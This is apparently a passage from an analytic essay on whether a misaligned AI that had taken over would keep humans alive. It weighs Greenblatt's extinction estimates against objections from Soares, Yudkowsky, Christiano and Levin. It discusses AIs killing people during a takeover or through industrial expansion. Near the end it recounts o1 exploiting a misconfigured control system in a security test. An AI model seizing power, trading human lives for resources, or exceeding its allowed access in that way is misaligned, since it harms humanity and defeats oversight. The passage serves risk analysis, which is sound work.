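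Soares objects that somebody would still have to pay the AI to spare humans, with something it wants, and would need a reason to choose humans over the endless other things they could buy, such as giant gold obelisks. He thinks an AI might plausibly save scans of human brains in case aliens wanted them. But storing a scan takes fewer resources than keeping a person alive, so this kind of trade may not keep anyone alive in the meantime.

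### How Greenblatt arrives at 50%

Greenblatt gives numerical estimates based on these arguments in his notes for Redwood Research. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power, and he counts extinction only if it follows within 300 years. He guesses that about half of all people would die, on average, and that the chance of extinction is about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

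He works out the effect of industry first, where c matters.

1. The chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive is about 85%.
2. The chance that a small motivation isn't enough is about 20%. The AI might be in a hurry or in a race, or it might simply never get round to it. Human organisations are bad at carrying out tiny, cheap priorities that have nothing to do with their main work, and an AI could be too.
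3. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the motivation is large, meaning more than one part in a thousand. That lowers the 20% to about 15%.
4. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.85 gives 72%. An AI might also not want to expand quickly, which helps slightly. So the chance that industry kills a large share of humanity is around 25%.

He then adds two other causes.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
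| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| An AI that wants people dead | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people on average, if industry hasn't caused extinction | 5% |

The last column adds up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points and brings the average to 50%.

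The result depends heavily on the first step, the probability that the AI cares at least a little about humans. One commenter, who finds the structure of the argument reasonable, puts this at no more than 10 to 15%: about 1% for preferences from training, 1% for acausal trade with humans elsewhere, and 5 to 10% for dealings with aliens. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15% in the multiplication raises the chance of mass death from industry from 28% to 87%. Greenblatt and the commenter could differ this much while agreeing on the resources needed to spare people.

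### When caring a little isn't enough

The first step also depends on what it means to care slightly. One reader objected that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI could prefer a universe with people to one without them, and still prefer one more galaxy to keeping people around.

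An example from the commenter who gave the 10 to 15% figure shows the problem. In it, an AI loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units for each star it puts to its own use. Killing everyone would lose it eight billion units, as much as eight million stars are worth to it. The commenter concludes that this AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive. But if it can reach 10²¹ stars, the low end of Ord's estimate, they are worth 10²⁴ units to it, so w is 8×10⁻¹⁵. At the rate at which cosmic expansion carries galaxies away, that would justify a delay of about 23 minutes. The AI would leave Earth its sunlight for as long as people wanted it, but it would kill everyone to avoid a longer delay at the start.

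Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which an agent is willing to give up a small share of whatever it has. The amount it would give up grows with its wealth, whereas the concern in the example stays the same size while everything else the AI could have gets bigger. He argues that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. That seems right about people, but nobody knows which kind of concern an AI would have.

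A commenter on MIRI's essay makes a similar point about prices on Earth. Even if an AI would pay $1 to keep you alive, that wouldn't buy the air, food and safe place to live that you'd need, because these would be expensive while machines were taking the planet apart.

### Forty-one stones

Yudkowsky and Soares also object that an AI could care about people and satisfy that concern with something else. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, refers to a parable in their book about aliens who care how many stones are in a nest. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a decent chance that some reader will bring forty-one stones into the house for a while, just to prove how varied human values are. People can come to care a little about almost anything they hear of. If an AI were like that, it might pick up "free people getting what they want" as one of its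 billions of preferences and spend a billionth of the universe on it.

They mostly doubt that AIs will pick up preferences so easily, since the habit looks like a human quirk, perhaps connected to peer pressure. Even if an AI did pick up a preference for preserving humanity, they expect its other preferences to distort it. People who love nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that eat animals alive if they had the power. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change some things about it too.

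The phrase also has many possible meanings. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them. Yudkowsky and Soares list these as illustrations, not predictions, to show how few ways of caring slightly about people would lead to a future people would want.

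Christiano thinks the target is wider than this suggests. If you are trying to help some creatures and they hate what you're doing, you would naturally try something else, and you don't need a complete theory of their welfare to notice that they would rather not die. Soares answers that people's preferences aren't very consistent, so they could agree to each of a long series of changes and end up with a result they would never have chosen. He adds that the exchange moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them.

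Christiano's reply works for an AI that cares what existing people want, but not for one that merely values having something human around, like the fourth agent in the table. In the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, its author describes an extreme case in which a superintelligence lets everyone now alive die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives. A commenter on MIRI's essay complains that people who expect AIs to keep humans alive rarely mention that some of the possible fates are worse than death.

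### Deaths in the takeover itself

Energy hardly matters in the last row of Greenblatt's table, because sparing people during a takeover mainly lowers the AI's chance of winning. If that chance fell from 90% to 89%, c would be about 1% of everything the AI could expect to own, which is ten million times the billionth. Even a motivation that Greenblatt counts as large could be smaller than that.

Killing people may not help an AI gain power. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity might start a pandemic or a nuclear war to stop people from fighting back or building a rival. But an AI that is quietly gaining power risks a much stronger response by killing people early, and it may need human allies for a while. Greenblatt also takes some reassurance from human coups, which usually kill a small share of the population. A critic replies that an AI, unlike the leaders of a coup, wouldn't want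 a population to rule.

Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) that Greenblatt puts too much weight on intermediate death tolls. People would fight rather than wait passively while industry boiled the oceans, and they would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths can rise very suddenly. Levin compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

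The airliner comparison is weak, because disasters that strike whole populations often stop partway. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people. Levin's point about resistance is better, since it applies to an AI that cares enough to save some people but not enough to avoid killing billions. But his point assumes that people could still do the AI some harm, and a much stronger AI could disarm them without killing them.

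Levin forecasts a 29% chance that humanity dies out or survives only as a tiny remnant, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Levin puts expected deaths after a takeover at about 89%, compared with Greenblatt's 50%, but the two figures may differ partly because they count different outcomes as takeovers. Levin's figure matches the forecast if only the first two outcomes count and the second kills half of people on average, since 29 points plus half of 8 is 33 out of 37. Greenblatt also counts takeovers in which hardly anyone dies. If those made up another 20 points of Levin's forecast, expected deaths after a takeover would be 58%.

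### What present models can show

Finally, Levin argues that the AI Greenblatt describes is too rational. According to Levin, when current models defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. A superintelligence that failed in the same way wouldn't compare w with c, and it might kill people even if doing so used a lot of its resources and put it at great risk.

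Present models usually treat people considerately, and If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that many observers already consider them fairly well aligned. A model that gives up even a thousandth of its success at a task to avoid harming someone has a w a million times higher than c, so its concern is large enough. Whether humans would be spared then depends on whether that concern is really for people and whether it would last.

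Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good behaviour now is weak evidence of how an AI would treat humans once it has far more options. A model that acts kindly 95% of the time isn't necessarily motivated mainly by kindness, because many different motives can produce kind behaviour in training. Those motives could lead to different behaviour when the AI has more options. A contributor to the 2024 discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* thinks the answer depends on how the AI went wrong. If commercial pressure produced a flawed but recognisable version of what developers wanted, the AI would probably keep some concern for human welfare alongside its other goals. If training produced something entirely different, it might have no such concern.

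Competition between AIs would do little to remove such a small concern, at least once they had left Earth. If sparing people slowed an AI's growth by a billionth each generation, the AI would be only a millionth behind its rivals after a thousand generations. Goal drift is a bigger danger. The 2026 experiments on inherited goal drift show that an agent can pick up its predecessor's departures from a goal, although the goal in those experiments was to make money for a fictional fund, not to protect anyone.

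Developers also choose which AIs to keep. Yudkowsky's MIRI essay describes a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that failed to start. The model scanned its surroundings, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer. Yudkowsky expects training on harder and harder problems to produce more of this persistence. He adds that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. So if an AI ended up in control of a star, developers would probably have selected it over many rounds for getting things done. They could not have selected it for sparing people it no longer needed, because nobody can run that test in advance.
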